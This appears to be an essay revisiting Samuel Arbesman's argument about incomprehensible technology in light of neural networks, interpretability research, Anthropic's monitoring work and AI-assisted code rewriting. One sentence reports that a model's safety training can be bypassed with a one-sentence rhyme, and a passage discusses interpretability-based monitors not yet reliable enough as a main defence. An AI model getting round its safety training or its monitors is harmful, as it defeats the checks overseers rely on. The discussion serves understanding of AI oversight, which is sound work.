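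In 2016 deep learning was one of Arbesman's many examples. On Galef's podcast he was more interested in failures that were already happening than in distant dangers from AI. Galef pointed out that the unintended consequences of a very advanced AI could look like malice, and Arbesman agreed that this was fair. His concession is awkward because he advises people to learn from bugs, and an observer who cannot see inside a system may not be able to tell a bug from a harmful goal.

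### Opacity without decades of patches

Deep learning is machine learning with large neural networks, which are programs made of many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets a network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that its behavior depends on. A toy example shows why the trained parameters are hard to interpret.

Suppose a program multiplies its input by a number *a* and then by a number *b*, and in every training example the output is six times the input. For an input of 1, the squared error is (*ab* − 6)². Training starts with arbitrary values of *a* and *b* and repeatedly moves each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If the steps are small, *a* and *b* both finish at about 2.45 when both start at 1, but at about 2.16 and 2.77 when *a* starts at 1 and *b* at 2.

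Both programs give the right answers, but nothing about multiplying by six explains why *a* is 2.16 in the second one. The value depends on where training happened to begin, and it means nothing without *b*. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn to predict the next piece of a text in much the same way, but with billions of numbers instead of two. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) compares building them to gardening. Martin Wattenberg, who studies these models at Harvard, told the magazine that a person can plant a tomato seed, water it and weed around it without knowing how the plant works.

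A trained neural network can be incomprehensible from the start, without years of accumulated changes. In Arbesman's calendar program, someone once knew why each odd rule was there, and the two retired IBM employees had understood the air traffic control microcode before that knowledge was lost. No one ever had such knowledge of a trained network, not even the engineers on the day they finished it. This makes it much easier for Arbesman to defend the claim that no living person fully understands some technologies. It gives less support to his stronger claim that no human ever could, since researchers have not been studying the insides of these networks for very long.

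Deep learning also weakens Lamport and Fairbanks's case for discipline. Each step in a neural network is simple arithmetic, so the network is still a mathematical object that people can reason about. But Lamport wanted programmers to say what a program was supposed to do and then show that it did so, and engineers often turn to machine learning because nobody can write that description down. Deep learning does less to weaken Kroll's demands, because a company can still explain what it built a system for and how it tested the system.

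Researchers disagree even about how well they understand language models. The blogger kripken (2026) finds this more confusing than the argument over whether the models are intelligent, since scientists in a field would normally agree on how well they understand their subject. Some of the disagreement may be about what "understand" means. Hochstein (2025), in *LLMs are weird, man*, writes that engineers know how a language model turns words into lists of numbers and how training works, but not how predicting text lets it carry out tasks that seem to need thought. Neuroscience similarly has good models of single neurons but no satisfactory account of how a brain represents the number two.

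### What Arbesman says now

Arbesman's next book on technology, *The Magic of Code*, came out in June 2025, and its mood is quite different. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 304*), he says public conversation about computing has become either hostile or ignorant, and he wanted to bring back the delight he felt as a child with an early Macintosh. He talks about abstraction mostly as a triumph, because it lets programmers build remarkable things while ignoring nearly everything underneath. In 2016 he gave equal weight to the ways it breaks down.

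Arbesman still makes the older argument. In *Science, Complexity and Humanistic Computation*, a 2025 podcast episode, he told the investor Jim O'Shaughnessy that AI systems and other very complex technologies rival living things in complexity and weirdness, and that people should therefore study them as the old naturalists studied nature. He also urged humility about what language models can't do, arguing that whenever someone says only humans have some ability, a model soon turns out to have it.

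In 2014 Arbesman had offered the weather as an example of how to live with something nobody fully understands, but in that conversation he separated prediction from understanding. Forecasters have improved their models by adding ever more detail, he said, but trying to hold such a model in one's head is futile. For insight he preferred a crude simulation such as the game SimCity, which is inaccurate about cities but shows players that small choices can have large, unexpected effects. A neural network is closer to the weather model, because it can be very good at its task while its makers learn little from it about why it works.

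Arbesman's later comments on AI are mostly about its uses. He thinks it lets people who can't program make software for themselves and their families, which he had long wanted. He also thinks language models help people get past what he calls jargon barriers. As young researchers, he and a colleague couldn't find a method for grouping their data because they didn't know which words to search for. They were about to invent a poor one when a statistician down the hall told them what they needed in under a minute. Such help bears on his 2016 thesis more than he says. He gave specialisation as one of the main reasons nobody understands a whole system, so a tool that translates between specialisms should weaken that cause, even if nobody understands the tool.

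Arbesman also puts more weight on choice. He told O'Shaughnessy that progress is an accumulation of choices and that he is disappointed by a lack of forethought about consequences. This partly addresses Peldszus's complaint that he had left people out, though he still doesn't say who should be responsible for a system nobody understands.

In *Why the Future Belongs to Curious People*, a 2026 conversation with O'Shaughnessy, Arbesman again recommended learning from glitches. But AI's opacity no longer seems to be one of his main subjects. Judging by their titles, the posts in his newsletter, *Cabinet of Wonders*, from September 2025 to August 2026 are mostly about the history of computing, simulation toys and research funding, and none is about whether anyone can understand AI.

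Three reviews of the new book did not take up the argument again either. American Scientist (2026) praised it as an ode to programming and said Arbesman locates the power of code in human choices. Washington Free Beacon's *Wired In*, by a research and development engineer, said he exaggerated what code does in society. The Arts Desk's *Samuel Arbesman* said the passages on AI were dating quickly. It quoted a warning near the end of the book that people must not accept "an unexamined view of our machines' outputs", and the reviewer hoped Arbesman would write another, more cautionary volume. The review does not mention that he had published something close to one nine years earlier.

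### Biological thinking inside a neural network

Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside trained neural networks, is probably the best test so far of Arbesman's advice to think like a biologist. The researchers did not get the idea from him, but in March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic titled their main paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and described their tools as a microscope.

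A single artificial neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the original model. The second network's components, called features, each tend to respond to one recognisable idea. The LessWrong post *Interpretability through two lenses* (2025) gives ducks and words ending in "-ing" as examples. For a particular prompt, the researchers traced which features activated which others and drew the result as a diagram. They then changed the original model's internal activity and checked whether its output changed as the diagram predicted.

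In one case they asked the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. It could have memorised an association between the two cities, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas. The diagram showed features for Texas becoming active along the way, and also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento.

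This is good evidence that the intermediate step was real, and it came from the kind of small experiment Arbesman recommends. Few biologists could do such an experiment so cleanly. A researcher can read every number in a neural network, run it again under identical conditions and change one thing at a time. In these respects a network is easier to study than the Entanglement, which nobody can pause or copy.

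The method has considerable limits, however. Lindsey and colleagues reported that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their diagrams describe the imitation network, which does not match the original exactly, and do not explain how the model selects which earlier words to use. A finding about one prompt may not hold for others. Ari, the Goodreads reader, had objected that studying particular parts does not scale to larger systems. The Dallas diagram seems to support this objection, because it covers only one sentence and the model can respond to almost any.

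*Interpretability through two lenses* makes a related criticism and draws nearly the same contrast between biology and physics as Arbesman, though it does not name him. Breaking a model into features produces millions of them, which can combine in an astronomical number of ways, so the explanation is itself complicated and needs explaining. The post recommends also looking for general laws. Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following each molecule, and something similar might work for neural networks.

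In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) make this idea more precise. They say emergence occurs when a system of many parts has new higher-level properties, which people can describe with a few effective variables instead of the detailed mechanism. If language models have such variables, people could understand a great deal about them without tracing any of their circuits.

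In the best reply, a commenter on the LessWrong post noted that people can sometimes get round a model's safety training with a one-sentence rhyme, which a theory that averages over millions of parameters would miss. For safety, the unusual case is often the one that matters. This is Arbesman's argument for attending to details, and it is stronger for neural networks than it was for petunias, though it doesn't make the details any easier to collect.

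In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from trying to explain networks fully and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Explaining all of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into text was going better, and these tools were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its working systems, but the team did not think them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

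Arbesman could fairly claim some support from this. A well-funded team tried to understand a technology completely, found this very hard, and settled for partial knowledge that it could use. But its change of priorities does not prove that full explanation is impossible. The warning about reliability also shows that partial understanding gives little reassurance when nobody can say which part is missing.

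### A problem to solve or a condition to work around

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does not think people should get used to this ignorance. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he called the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Arbesman claims nearly the opposite in *Overcomplicated*, that ordinary technology became too complex to understand fully some time ago. The toy example suggests that Amodei has a point, since earlier engineers had at least chosen the parts they later lost track of.

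Amodei thought that AI systems comparable to a country of geniuses might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and he found it unacceptable for people to know nothing about how they worked. He wanted researchers to develop something like a medical scan for AI models, and he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027. The team's later change of priorities does not abandon that goal, because a scan can find problems in a model without fully explaining how it works. But the goal remains some way off if the monitors can't yet serve as the main defence.

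A month after Amodei, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott took nearly the opposite view in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that neural networks are complex systems, like brains or the weather, and are therefore hard to explain in terms of their smallest parts. A large model may take up a terabyte of storage, and they thought nobody should expect to compress that into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They recommended working from the top down, by studying the broader patterns in a model's internal activity and learning to control them.

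Neither essay is a reply to Arbesman, but each overlaps with part of his position. Hendrycks and Hiscott share his diagnosis and much of his reasoning about complexity, but they conclude that researchers should spend less time on the fine detail that a naturalist would collect. Amodei's company has done more than most to collect that detail, in the hope of an understanding that Arbesman thinks people will not fully reach.

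Hendrycks and Hiscott differ less from Amodei in practice than it seems. They want enough knowledge to control a model's behaviour, and he would accept a reliable scan. The two sides disagree about where to look. Arbesman's advice doesn't resolve this, because he tells people to choose the scale at which they study a system but not how to choose it. He also doesn't share Amodei's urgency. Amodei's main worry is that there won't be time to learn, whereas Arbesman's method of running into surprises and learning from them depends on having that time.

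### Whether cheap rewriting restores understanding

AI has also changed the argument about ordinary code. Arbesman had said that kluges survive partly because replacing an old system is often prohibitively expensive. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner reports moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Anthropic's Claude rewrote about 535,000 lines of code while one engineer supervised. The conditions were favourable, since Sumner created Bun and Anthropic owns it. Even so, cost now looks like a much weaker reason to keep an old system, at least for software with good tests.

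At that speed the work covered about 49,000 lines a day, or 100 a minute over an eight-hour day, which is too fast for anyone to read code closely. An engineer who already knew the old program might understand the new one fairly well, because this kind of port can keep the overall design. But if the people who understood the old program have retired, as Arbesman said of the US tax authority's systems, a faithful translation would leave their successors with newer code that has the same unexplained rules.

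A rewrite can still make a program safer. Rust's compiler, which turns the code into something a machine can run, rejects many programs that would misuse memory, except in sections that programmers mark as unsafe. Engineers therefore gain some assurance about every route through the code without reading it all, as in the counter example. A proof that the old and new programs always behaved alike would show that the translation was faithful, but it would not explain why the old program behaved as it did, and any bug in the original would carry over to the new one.

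Arbesman's other objection to starting again, that the replacement tends to become just as complex, has held up better. Speaking about schools in his 2026 conversation with O'Shaughnessy, he added that people will probably understand the new system less well than the old one. He preferred piecemeal change, an idea he took from the philosopher Karl Popper. Rewriting used to be so expensive that people had to think hard before they discarded a system, but now they can discard one before anyone has worked out what it was for.

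New software can reach this condition almost immediately. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduces, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described "vibe coding", in which he told an AI what he wanted, accepted every change and stopped reading the code. He wrote that the code grew "beyond my usual comprehension". When the AI could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until the bug went away. Fairbanks had described engineers who try one change after another until the tests pass, but those engineers were working on programs they had inherited from someone else.

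Appleton (2025), in *Interesting links, papers, and tiny thoughts*, repeats Steve Krouse's observation that vibe code and legacy code are much the same, "code that nobody understands". Appleton adds that understanding ranges continuously from full to none, and that no professional developer works with none. The old complaint that none of this is new has also returned. When Hochstein wrote in early 2026 that nobody knows how the whole system works, Tanglao (2026) replied that this had been true since the worldwide telephone network, and probably long before.

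People can also lose track of their own code without AI. Arbesman told Rutt that he had once written a Perl program and could not understand it the next day. Not understanding the code hardly matters for the small household programs he hopes people will make. *Wired In* retells his story of a friend who used ChatGPT to build a phone app in a programming language the friend did not know. The app points to the centre of the galaxy, so an error in it would not hurt anyone.

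One of the clearest statements of the worry about AI-written software came from Arbesman's own firm, Lux Capital. *The new alchemy of computer coding*, published the day before his book, imagines someone using AI to build an app that tracks aircraft. Programmers tend to assume that airports never move and that flights always take off and land at airports, and both assumptions are false. The essay asks whether the AI would find such edge cases if its user didn't know about them, and who would be responsible if it missed them. A programmer writing Arbesman's calendar program had to learn about leap years and Arizona's timekeeping to write the rules for them, whereas someone who asks an AI for a calendar may get all those rules without learning that they exist.
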